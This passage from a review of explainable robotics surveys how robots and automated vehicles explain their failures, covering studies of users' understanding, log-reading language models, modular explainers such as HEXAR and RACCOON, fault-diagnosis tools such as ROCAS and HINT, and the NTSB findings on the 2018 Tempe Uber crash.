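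The most direct comparison of the two kinds of understanding comes from a hospital ward. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) had a TIAGo robot patrol the rooms of a rehabilitation unit for elderly patients day and night for five weeks. The robot sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. Staff could press a button for further explanation. The 31 participants, all nurses or nursing assistants, answered multiple-choice questions about the robot and rated how well they understood each topic. The researchers converted the answers and ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, then compared topics that participants had a way to learn about with topics they did not.

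Nineteen participants answered the questions immediately before and after an introductory tutorial:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated, topics in the tutorial | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Tested, topics in the tutorial | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Self-rated, other topics | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Tested, other topics | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The tutorial made people feel they understood things it had never mentioned. Their test scores on those topics barely rose, and the change was not statistically significant. Over the following weeks, people who spent more time logged in to the robot's app rated their understanding higher but scored lower on topics they had no way of learning about (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues think that users fill the gaps with their intuitive expectations, and that nothing the robot does corrects them.

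The test was small. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.2, and the two questions on topics in the tutorial are almost identical as printed. The number of people who answered also varied from week to week. More importantly, every participant had the explanation button, so the study can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced the false confidence. It does show that a researcher who asked only for self-ratings would have wrongly concluded that the staff were learning about the robot.

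Other research is mixed on whether people's ratings of explanations rise with objective measures. Gebellí and colleagues cite one earlier study in which they did and another in which the ratings, on average, fell as the objective measures rose.

Trust has a similar problem. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that trust should match what the robot can do, because overtrust can be dangerous. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that high trust in an automated car may make drivers less attentive and less able to take over. An explanation that raises trust in a car that is about to fail could therefore do harm. In the strategy game study, causal explanations helped people predict the agent but had no significant effect on their trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed their benefit.

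Testing people's understanding doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. Han and Norton describe a method that generates rationales, which justify an action as a bystander might, without trying to reveal the algorithm. A rationale can lead people to correct predictions in ordinary situations. To distinguish it from a faithful explanation, researchers would have to test people in a situation where the two lead to different predictions.

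For example, one of the hospital robot's stored explanations was that it had assumed a door was closed because it found no path into the room. A more natural but false explanation would be that its camera had recognised a closed door. People who had heard either explanation would expect an alert at a closed door. If a laundry trolley blocked an open doorway, those who had heard the true explanation should still expect an alert, while those who had heard the false one should not. None of the studies in the table gave people a true and a false explanation and compared them in this way.

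## Systems that explain a whole robot

A program must supply the content of the speech, displays and replays described in the previous section. If someone asks about a missing coffee, the explanation could come from any of the robot's modules. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) reviewed explanation systems published since 2015 and concluded that these systems still could not fully explain a robot's complex behaviour.

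Researchers who try to explain the whole robot have used two main designs. In one, a single language model reads records from across the robot and answers any question about them. In the other, modules have their own explainers, and another program selects which explainer answers.

### A language model that reads the logs

Programs in ROS publish short text messages about their own activity on a topic called /rosout. *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Scheltinga and Pek, 2024) gives an example of such a log after a failure. The researchers sent a simulated TIAGo robot to three waypoints, the last inside an obstacle on the robot's map. In simplified form, the log records that the robot reached the first two, failed to get a plan for the third, rotated on the spot to try to recover, and gave up because it could not find a valid plan.

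An early program by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues used hand-written rules to answer two fixed questions about such runs. According to Scheltinga and Pek, it gave an obstacle as the reason for a change of path if the robot's distance from its goal had grown past a threshold while an obstacle was nearby. Engineers can easily check a rule like this, but users can ask only those two questions.

Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, used a language model instead. A long log can exceed the amount of text such a model accepts, so they relied on retrieval-augmented generation, which passes on only the messages that resemble the question. An embedding model converts every log message xᵢ into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The user's question q goes through the same conversion. The program then picks messages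 one at a time, for instance by taking the one with the highest value of

λ · sim(xᵢ, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function sim is the similarity of two lists, the maximum runs over the messages xⱼ already picked, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps out near-copies, which matters because robots log the same message many times. Finally, the language model receives the question, the chosen messages and fixed instructions, and writes the answer.

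Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tried this on a navigation test from the European Robotics League, a competition for social robots, and asked technical users to rate the explanations. According to Scheltinga and Pek, the questionnaire's six criteria focused on users' expectations and satisfaction. People who can read a log will notice an answer that contradicts it, but they are less likely to notice if the log leaves out the root cause, the earliest fault or condition that accounts for the failure.

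Retrieval can also miss a root cause that is in the log. If the owner of a home robot asks why there is no coffee, messages about cups and kitchens resemble the question more than a message that the localisation module's position estimate had become uncertain, even though that uncertainty may be the cause.

Reading the whole log would solve that problem, but it wouldn't supply information that was never logged. In the waypoint example, the simplified log doesn't record that the waypoint was inside an obstacle. A language model can repeat that no valid plan existed and may produce an explanation, but the log contains no evidence for it. Scheltinga and Pek added their own log messages to provide more detail.

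They also fine-tuned language models, or trained them further on examples of the task. They recorded 75 simulated runs and attached an average of 12 questions to each, giving 900 examples, with answers written by GPT-4o, a larger language model. In a follow-up, *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga used GPT-4o to rewrite the fine-tuned model's answers for experts or non-experts at three lengths. A panel of three language models preferred the rewritten answers, and a study with 17 roboticists checked the panel's judgments.

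GPT-4o wrote the training answers, rewrote the new ones and was one of the three judges, so the panel's preference may partly reflect GPT-4o's own style. The roboticists were more independent, but they too could judge only from the log. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) gives its language model a growing database of known errors as well as the logs.

### Summaries of what happened

A log contains what each module's programmer thought worth recording. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) builds a more even record from the robot's sensors. It turns images from a depth camera into a scene graph, a list of objects and relations such as "cup on counter". It then combines the scene graph with recorded sounds and the steps of the robot's plan to produce a text summary that a language model can read.

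To explain the failure, the program then uses the summary to check whether each subgoal of the plan succeeded, according to Love and colleagues. If a subgoal failed, the program prompts the language model about how the robot carried out the plan. If every subgoal succeeded, it prompts the model about the plan itself.

Suppose a home robot's subgoals are to reach the kitchen, pick up a cup and return. If the cup is still on the counter after the second step, the language model has to explain a failed grasp. If all three subgoals succeed but the cup is empty, it has to find the flaw in the plan, which has no step for filling the cup.

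The explanation also goes to a second program, which plans a correction. Liu and colleagues report that the explanations helped this program correct failures. This is a more demanding test than a satisfaction rating, because a correction based on a false explanation will often fail. The test isn't conclusive, since a robot may succeed just by trying again, whatever the explanation was.

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that narrates a robot's experience in a similar way. RONAR combines the plan and a scene graph with the states of the robot's base and joints. These data are hard to put into words because they arrive at different rates and in large amounts. Wang and colleagues collected a dataset on real robots and report that the narration improved users' experience of transparency and failure analysis.

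*Episodic Memory Verbalization* (2024) handles even longer records by storing a robot's experience as a tree. A language model opens only the branches needed to answer a question, so answering takes little computation even with months of data.

A summary made from camera images can misrepresent what the robot acted on, because it describes the scene rather than what the robot's own modules detected in it.

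### Answers from the robot's own modules

EDAN, an assistive robot at the German Aerospace Center, is a wheelchair with a camera, a robot arm and a hand. Its developers give the example of EDAN's object locator missing a microwave that appears in the camera image. If the user asks whether EDAN can locate the microwave, a vision-language model that receives the same image might answer yes because the microwave is visible. That answer would be wrong about the robot, which can't fetch a meal from a microwave it hasn't located.

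*RACCOON* (Bustamante Gomez, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the content of an answer from the robot's modules. An earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*, describes how the researchers collected 322 example questions and labelled each with the module that could answer it. "Can you perceive the mug?" belongs to the world model, which lists the objects EDAN has located, and "Why cannot I grasp the mug?" belongs to the module that tracks which tasks are possible. Eight of the ten labels stand for modules, and the other two are for toxic questions and for questions that are deceptive or that no module can answer.

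A classifier trained on the examples predicts the label of each new question. The program also takes the labels of the two most similar examples, in case the question concerns more than one module. Each selected module returns a short text about its current state, and a language model answers from those texts. In a test on the example questions, the selection included the right label 93.5% of the time and contained 1.49 labels on average.

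Bustamante and colleagues then asked 63 questions about two cluttered scenes, using a simulation of the robot. RACCOON's answers agreed with the robot's internal state in 92.1% of cases, compared with 31.7% for LLaVA, a vision-language model that received only the camera images. LLaVA could therefore match the internal state only by luck or when the object locator had detected everything. The comparison shows that an image is a poor substitute for the robot's own records, but it is little evidence of how well RACCOON would explain a failure, because most of the questions concerned which objects EDAN could locate. One author judged all the answers, so Bustamante and colleagues call the results preliminary.

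A second experiment tested whether selecting modules first helps. The language model took 9.35 seconds per answer when it received texts for all ten labels, compared with 3.99 with selection. One author also checked the answers to 12 of the questions. All the answers produced with selection were truthful, but some produced without it were not. Bustamante and colleagues warn that the prompt's wording or the compressed version of the language model they used may have contributed to this.

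RACCOON selects modules by the wording of the question. This works for "Do you locate the mug?", where the person names what they want to know about. But someone who asks about a missing coffee names only the symptom, and the fault may be in a module that has nothing to do with coffee.

### One explainer for each kind of module

In all of these language-model systems, one model generates every explanation. Winikoff argued for a modular alternative in a 2024 theoretical paper. According to Love and colleagues' summary, the problems he raised include how to coordinate several explainers, connect them to the robot's components and store the relevant data over time.

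In 2022, Stange and colleagues published an architecture for social robots that explain their own behaviour. The design required that people be able to inspect its components and interpret the messages between them. But according to Love and colleagues, one central module still produced the explanations, using information from the robot's decision-making and its memory of past episodes.

HEXAR, built by Love and colleagues, has separate explainers for different modules. The argument is that modules differ too much for one technique to explain them all. LIME, for example, can rank the inputs to a classifier, but it is of little use for explaining a program that is waiting for a person to reply.

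The robot emits a stream of events V, such as log messages and status reports. A component explainer e is a program fₑ that explains one module, or a few, and observes a part Vₑ of the events. Given a question q and a context C, it returns an explanation in words:

xₑ = fₑ(q, C)

A selector observes its own part of the events, Vₛ, and chooses the set of explainers that should answer:

Eₛ = select(q, Vₛ)

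The selector also prepares the context and merges the answers if there are several. One explainer can call another. For example, if a handover module uses a grasping module, the handover explainer could call the grasping explainer. The explainers all subscribe to messages that the robot already publishes, so engineers can add HEXAR without changing the robot's software. The quality of the explanations depends on how detailed those messages are.

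Love and colleagues installed HEXAR on a TIAGo robot with a task planner and four skills, and deliberately used a different technique for each explainer:

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan, any errors in turning it into skills, and the status of each skill |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered navigation logs, with a long list of examples of what they can reveal |
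| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success, and a language model rephrases it |
| Text to speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance took too long |
| Pizza recommender | LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most |

The selector first looks up the robot's last plan. If a skill failed, that skill's explainer answers the question, and if the plan was invalid, the planner's explainer does. A language model chooses an explainer from the wording of the question only if the selector finds neither kind of failure. The context contains the task, its start and end times, the sequence of skills with their results, and whether the plan was valid.

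This rule gives HEXAR an advantage over RACCOON on questions such as "What happened?", which don't mention any module, because the selector can still find the failed skill in the record.

### Twenty staged situations

Love and colleagues tested HEXAR in 20 situations staged in a studio apartment. Eight involved asking for help, six navigation, four planning, one speech and one choosing a pizza. They left the robot plugged into its charger, blocked its path, enabled a joystick that overrides its navigation, and inserted faulty plans by hand. They ran each situation with three wordings of the task and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 explanations per method.

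The experiment compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One gave a single language model all the logs and settings that HEXAR could use. The other called all five explainers every time and had a language model merge their answers. Every language model was phi4, the small model that often cited non-existent variables in the test on the memory exercise.

Three authors graded the explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They checked each one for the root cause and for false statements, and disagreed in about 1% of cases.

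| | HEXAR | One language model | All five explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Contained the root cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

Love and colleagues created the faults, so they knew the true cause in each case. Their experiment tests accuracy better than the ratings of log-based explanations did, because the judges who gave those ratings had only the log.

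Calling all five explainers usually produced the root cause, but often with a false claim added. When the robot was on its charger and could not fetch a coffee, HEXAR explained that charging disables autonomous navigation. The merged explanation gave the same reason but added that the plan was wrong because it left out the trip to the kitchen. The plan was sound. The planner's explainer, a language model, had to explain a failed task and made up a fault. Love and colleagues attribute most of this method's poor accuracy to such made-up faults.

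A selector is one way to prevent this. Another would be to let each explainer answer that its module had worked properly. The language model that merged the answers was told only to select the relevant information, so the experiment doesn't show how well five explainers would have done if they had been more cautious.

A third approach, published by Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues in May 2026, combines a language model with an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate. The ontology keeps the explanation logically consistent, and the language model makes it fluent. Consistency would rule out some invented claims, but a missing trip to the kitchen is logically possible, so a program would still have to compare the explanation with the actual plan.

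HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. The exception involved a faulty plan for delivering a book, which left out the trip to the living room. When asked why it hadn't gone there, the robot replied that it did not have enough information. The selector had chosen the navigation explainer instead of the planner's. No skill had failed, so the language model presumably made this choice. The question sounds like one about navigation, but the robot had made no trip for the navigation explainer to explain.

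About a dozen of HEXAR's 180 explanations missed the root cause or contained something false. The selector chose the wrong explainer only once, so almost all of these errors came from correctly chosen explainers. Further improvement therefore depends on better component explainers.

### How far the result generalises

Much of HEXAR's lead over the single language model came from one skill, asking for help, which was involved in eight of the 20 situations. HEXAR used the causal model for this skill, and the single model did much worse. The single model was competitive on navigation, planning, speech and pizza. A robot with simpler skills might gain speed from HEXAR but little accuracy.

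The staged faults also suited the explainers. The speech explainer can report only one problem, an utterance that takes too long, and that was the only speech fault in the test. It could not have described an unplugged loudspeaker, for example. The same team built the explainers and chose the faults, and marking the answers blind does not correct for that. A fairer test would have other people choose the faults after the explainers are finished.

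The effective sample is also smaller than the number of explanations, because nine explanations share each of the 20 situations. A method that can't explain one fault may fail nine times for the same reason. All the situations came from one robot in one home. No users took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations would help anyone decide what to do next.

The choice of language model may matter most. Small models have difficulty with long inputs, and both HEXAR and RACCOON used models that could run on a single computer. A larger model that read all the logs might produce fewer false statements and miss fewer causes. Love and colleagues suggest comparing language models in future work. Until someone does, their result is stronger evidence for specialised explainers on robots that have to run their own language model, as a home robot might because of privacy or an unreliable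 connection, than on robots that can use a large model over the internet.

### Finding the right part or explaining the interaction

Love and colleagues assigned each situation to one relevant module, and HEXAR called one explainer for each question. The experiment therefore tests routing, or finding the right module for someone who doesn't know which one to ask about. HEXAR does this very well, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can explain a failure that arises from several modules interacting.

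A few of the situations involve more than one module. In one, the robot finds a person who could help but can't reach them because of obstacles. In another, poor navigation makes it approach the person awkwardly. Asking for help includes approaching the person, so the explainer for asking for help could deal with both situations without calling the navigation explainer. In a third, poor localisation makes the robot drive badly, and the navigation explainer handled this alone. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers depended little on one another.

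The missing coffee from the start of the report is a harder case, because a localisation error sent the robot to the wrong counter. Navigation would report success, and only the search for the cup would report a failure. If this robot had an explainer for each skill, HEXAR's selector would call the search explainer, which would report that no cup was in view. This is true, but it isn't the root cause. The selector's rule finds the skill that reported a failure, but the fault began in localisation, which reported none.

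The framework could give a better answer if the selector called several explainers, or if the search explainer called the one for localisation. A program would then need a record of which modules depend on each other and which messages each had received before the failure. The experiment's merging step received only the explainers' answers, so it couldn't have traced a fault from one module to the next.

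On a fault like this, the ranking in the table might change. A single language model that reads all the logs would receive the messages from localisation, whereas HEXAR's selector would leave them out. But the model would still have to work out how the modules are connected, and some evidence suggests that this is difficult for language models. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested several of them with questions about the structure of robot software. Of their 300 wrong answers, 297 were about whether two nodes exchange messages. This suggests that connections were the main difficulty, though part of that share may reflect how often the question was asked.

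The list of ROS topics already contains this information, so an explanation system doesn't have to rely on a language model for it. A selector could start from the failed skill and use the list to work backwards through the modules that supplied its input, calling each one's explainer in turn. For the missing coffee, it would still need outside evidence of the robot's true position, such as a camera image of the wrong counter.

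## Fault diagnosis and accident investigation

Engineers who debug automated vehicles and officials who investigate crashes already trace failures back through modules that supply each other's input, as the selector had to do at the end of the previous section. They explain how a whole architecture produced an outcome, but they call this fault diagnosis, root-cause analysis or accident investigation, and seldom explainable AI.

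In their mapping study of January 2026, Shaw and colleagues divide debugging into locating a fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. They note that the second step overlaps with explainable AI. They report that researchers have studied debugging automated driving systems far less than testing them. They exclude end-to-end driving networks, partly because many debugging techniques need access to the modules inside the system.

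### Separating a fault from its consequences

When a sensor fails, every module that relies on it may raise an alarm. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem on automated shuttle buses that drive in public traffic in Germany. The law requires a safety driver on board, but on public-transport runs the driver is not an expert, so many simultaneous alarms would be of little use to them.

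Small programs called monitors check the shuttle's software. One measures how often data arrive from the laser scanner, another measures the delay of the obstacle map, and another evaluates the position estimate. The diagnosis system combines their reports into eight groups, including sensors, localisation, perception and planning. Engineers also supply a dependency graph, in which localisation depends on the sensors and perception depends on localisation. If one group reports an error, the groups that depend on it switch to "ignore" and turn grey on the driver's display.

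The team tested this by deliberately causing faults. A sensor failure triggered errors in several groups without the graph, but only the sensor group ended up in error with it. Localisation still briefly showed an error first, and a driver who looked at the screen at that moment would have blamed the wrong group. This happened because the localisation monitor detected the missing data sooner than the sensor monitor, which averages over time.

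The system also takes account of what the shuttle is doing. A missing driving plan is an error on the road but not at a bus stop, where the shuttle is waiting for its next destination.

Such a graph would help explain the missing coffee only if a monitor detected the localisation error. Greying out dependent groups can also hide a second, unrelated fault in one of them. Orf and colleagues demonstrated the system in six staged scenarios but did not report how often it finds the right source.

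### Changing the scene, then the settings

Monitors catch only the problems they were designed to catch. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead replays an accident in a simulator and searches for small changes that would have prevented it. It looks for both something in the surroundings that triggered the accident and a software setting that let it happen.

In one example, LAV, an open-source driving system, stopped in a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. A neural network in LAV estimates from the camera image how likely it is that the car needs to brake, and LAV brakes fully whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1. The estimate is normally close to zero unless there is a red light, but the truck raised it to about 0.2.

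ROCAS first alters the scene without changing the software. It can move vehicles, change their speed or colour, switch traffic lights and remove buildings. It searches for changes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates and favours small changes to objects near and in front of the car. The other road users must keep roughly to their original paths, because otherwise the program could prevent any collision by stopping all the traffic. In the roundabout example, removing the truck was enough to prevent the collision.

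ROCAS now has two recordings of almost the same drive, one with the accident and one without. It compares the messages between modules at each moment. If one of the four values in a simple message differs, the difference score is 0.25. Small differences occur throughout because simulations are noisy, so ROCAS looks for sudden jumps. It starts from the commands to the steering and brakes and works back through the modules to the earliest jump that led to the others.

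Finally, ROCAS restores the original scene and changes only the settings of that module. This narrowing is necessary because Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving system, has 1,114 settings. A search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. These are three of the results:

| Accident | Change to the scene that prevented it | Change to the settings that prevented it |
|---|---|---|
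| Apollo treated a slow car as stationary and hit it | The car drives at 1.2 m/s instead of 0.98 | Apollo treats cars as stationary below 0.50 m/s instead of 0.99 |
| LAV stopped for a red truck | No truck | Braking threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1 |
| LAV stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it | The light is green | Braking threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.1 |

The first row gives a good explanation. The car was moving just slowly enough for Apollo to treat it as stationary. The explanation in the last row is more doubtful. With a threshold of 0.9, LAV would ignore the wrong light, but it might also ignore the right one whenever the network's confidence was below 90%. Changing the threshold prevented the accident, but the root cause is more likely the network's error about which light applied, and ROCAS cannot change the network.

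Feng and colleagues checked for side effects by running the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives. The cars completed their missions more often than before, but that doesn't establish that they would stop at every red light. Feng and colleagues say that to understand the accident, a person still has to examine how the software uses a setting.

ROCAS was tested on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. For two of the types, it found no software setting responsible, because the software lacked a feature that would have helped, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side while stationary. ROCAS also needs driving software made of separate modules. For an end-to-end driving network, it could identify an outside cause, such as a red truck, but no cause inside the software.

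### Moving the robot to test its camera

ROCAS works after the event, in a simulator, whereas *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that diagnoses its own camera while the robot is operating. The paper's example is a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid by tracking points on its surface. If the spacecraft suddenly finds fewer points, the lens may be damaged, the view may be too dark or too bright, or the spacecraft may be spinning.

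The program computes six test results from the camera data, such as the number of points found and the number that stay in the same place from one image to the next. It uses structural causal models to predict what these results would be under each fault and each possible movement of the spacecraft. It then updates its belief in each fault:

wᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ(t) · p(r | do(u), do(δᵢ)) / Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · p(r | do(u), do(δⱼ))

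Here wᵢ is the belief in fault δᵢ, u is the movement and r is the set of test results. Suppose darkness and a damaged lens seem equally likely, and the observed results have a probability of 0.6 in darkness and 0.2 with a damaged lens. The belief in darkness then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If both probabilities were 0.6, both beliefs would stay at 0.5.

The spacecraft can avoid such uninformative results by turning. Damaged pixels stay in the same place in the image while the asteroid moves across it, so the faults become easier to distinguish. The program searches for movements that separate the predictions as much as possible, with a penalty for straying too far off course.

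Every method in the comparison correctly identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that chose its own movements identified mild ones. Random movements did worse, and the results from fixed thresholds depended heavily on the scene.

The experiment covers three faults, and the program assumes that only one occurs at a time. Its beliefs always sum to one across the listed faults, so it attributes any unlisted fault it detects to a listed one. Han and colleagues also sampled the expected test results from the same simulated environment as the faults, and results from a real camera would match them less closely.

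### A car that never overtakes

Some faults are errors in the code itself, which changing the settings would not reveal. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a program that takes the recording of a failed drive and produces a ranked list of suspicious code. The paper's main example is a real bug that makes Apollo stay behind an almost stationary car although there is plenty of room to pass.

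The planner responds sensibly to the prediction module's output, which is that the other car may get in the way. That prediction is wrong because of a faulty filter. Apollo predicts several possible paths for a nearby car, and the filter is supposed to remove lane changes when the car is very close, so that Apollo doesn't become too cautious. But the programmer forgot to limit the filter to lane changes, so it also removed the path on which the car stays in its lane.

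Invented numbers make the effect clear. Suppose the filter applies to paths that come within ten metres of Apollo's car:

| Path of the car ahead | Probability | Distance | Intended filter | Faulty filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.9 | 6 m | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Moves into the overtaking lane | 0.1 | 12 m | Keeps it | Keeps it |

With the intended filter, the prediction module picks the first path and the planner overtakes. The faulty filter leaves only the second path, so the planner waits for a lane change that never happens. A saliency map of the network that assigned the probabilities would not help, because the network's output was correct.

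HINT first looks for the faulty module. It finds the period in which the car broke a formal rule, such as a requirement to complete its task, and reconstructs a top-down view of the scene. A language model then proposes hypotheses, which determine what evidence HINT checks in the recording. A module is suspect if its inputs do not account for its output or if later events contradict that output. HINT also has to decide whether an abnormal output is the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or a coincidence. In this case, the planner's caution is a consequence of the prediction, and the recording contradicts the prediction by showing that the other car hardly moved.

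The second phase searches the module's code, which for prediction runs to more than 29,000 lines. HINT keeps only the tasks that could have run in this scene. For each task, one language-model agent works out from the design documents what the code should do, without seeing the code. Another works out what the code does, without seeing the documents. The program scores the mismatch:

S = p₀ + (V − p₀) · R_g · R_c

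V is the size of the mismatch, R_g measures how well the documents support the intended behaviour, R_c is the share of the relevant code that the agent analysed, and p₀ is one divided by the number of tasks. HINT drops tasks that score below 0.3. With ten tasks and both V and R_c at 0.9, a task scores 0.68 if R_g is 0.8, but only 0.24 if R_g is 0.2, so HINT drops it in the second case. HINT can therefore miss a serious error because that part of the code is poorly documented.

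### What the 77.8% means

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on nine real bugs and on 63 cases with faults they had inserted. They report an end-to-end Class@5 accuracy of 77.8% on the real bugs, which means that the faulty class was among the first five on the list for seven of the nine. A class is a unit of code that groups related data and functions, and "end-to-end" means that HINT had to find the module by itself.

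For comparison, they used Claude Code, a general programming agent made by the company Anthropic, both alone and with HINT's diagnostic scripts:

| | Real bugs: faulty class ranked first | Real bugs: in the top five | Inserted faults: in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 66.7% |
| Claude Code | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 28.6% |
| Claude Code with HINT's scripts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 55.6% |

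On real bugs, HINT's lead over Claude Code is two cases. The larger set of inserted faults is stronger evidence that its method helps, although such faults may be easier to find. The paper also reports different results for HINT on the same nine bugs. HINT ranked the faulty class first in 44.4% of cases in the end-to-end test, but in 22.2% in another part of the evaluation.

Zheng and colleagues compared HINT with Claude Code and two specialised programs, AutoFL and LocAgent, giving every method the faulty module in advance. HINT placed the faulty class in its top five for eight of the nine real bugs, against five for Claude Code, four for LocAgent and three for AutoFL.

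HINT assumes that each failure has one dominant faulty module, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark fits this assumption because they created each case by putting one fault into a working version of Apollo. The benchmark contains no perception faults, and every failure followed within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. It therefore doesn't test HINT on faults that need two modules to cause harm or that take a minute to do so.

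### Finding the file and explaining the failure

An engineer who has found the right class may still not understand the failure. Shaw and colleagues cite a study that found that tools for ranking suspicious code do not always shorten repairs, because they don't match the way developers work. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) measured finding the right class separately from understanding the failure, using real incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks.

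Seegers and colleagues start with a short ticket and a recording of several gigabytes. The ticket may give a time that is minutes too late and may include the reporter's own theory of the cause. In early experiments, a single language-model agent tended to adopt that theory or settle on the first plausible cause. The researchers therefore remove the theory from the ticket and give it to one agent, which has to look for evidence for and against it. Other agents investigate without seeing it. Each uses an established technique, such as a fault tree, which works down from the symptom to the conditions that could have produced it. A hypothesis ranks higher if several agents reach it independently.

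In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs drove onto the edge. The person who reported the fault had noticed that the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, and blamed the speed control. The real cause was that the software searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched the search off and the truck no longer detected the edge. All three hypotheses from a single agent followed the reported theory. One of the agents that hadn't seen the theory found the real cause, but the workflow ranked its hypothesis third because no other agent had reached it.

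The team compared the workflow with a single agent that had the same model and tools, on 12 past incidents:

| | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty module in the top three hypotheses | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function | 6 | 4 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Two engineers who knew how each fault had been repaired then judged the workflow's explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine cases, the other in four. In three cases, the workflow named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its account of what went wrong. In another case, both accepted the explanation although it named none of the code that the repair had changed. These cases show that locating a fault is different from explaining it, and HINT's 77.8% measures only how often the fault was located.

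The engineers' disagreement also suggests that explanations are hard to evaluate consistently. They disagreed on five of 12 cases even though they knew the real repair and had a written scale. They agreed that the workflow's timelines of events were useful in eight cases, including some in which every hypothesis was wrong.

### The Tempe crash

Official investigators go beyond the software. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's recorded data let the investigators reconstruct its last seconds:

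| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown again, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, but held back braking for one second |
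| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator took the wheel |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its predictions therefore did not reflect her several seconds of steady movement across the road, and it often treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

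Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it was designed to warn the operator and slow down gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving.

That left the operator as the last safeguard. She had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings of what they were doing. They also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient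 oversight of testing.

A tool that assumes a single faulty module would handle this crash badly, because the changing labels, the lost history and the delayed braking all contributed. Each had a reason that seemed acceptable by itself. Uber told the investigators that its revised software, run on the same scene in simulation, would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. ROCAS produces this kind of evidence, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which changes mattered. Simulating the car also couldn't have revealed that Uber rarely reviewed the videos of its operators.

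*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later case, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Its perception software misjudged the situation, and its planner made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. As in Tempe, an explanation that covered only perception would leave out the planning decision through which the error led to an injury.

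### What a robot has to record

All these methods depend on recordings. The Tempe investigators needed records of the labels the system assigned, the paths it predicted, and when it suppressed braking, as well as video of the operator. A log of only images and final steering commands would not have shown that the system had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

The amount of data varies widely. Feng and colleagues keep the last 30 seconds before an accident, about 30 megabytes on average, but they can rerun the drive in a simulator. The mining trucks produce gigabytes in a few minutes. When the shuttle's monitors detect a fault, they save up to 30 seconds of past data. That works if the monitors detect the fault promptly, but if a person reported it several minutes later, the data from the original fault would be gone.

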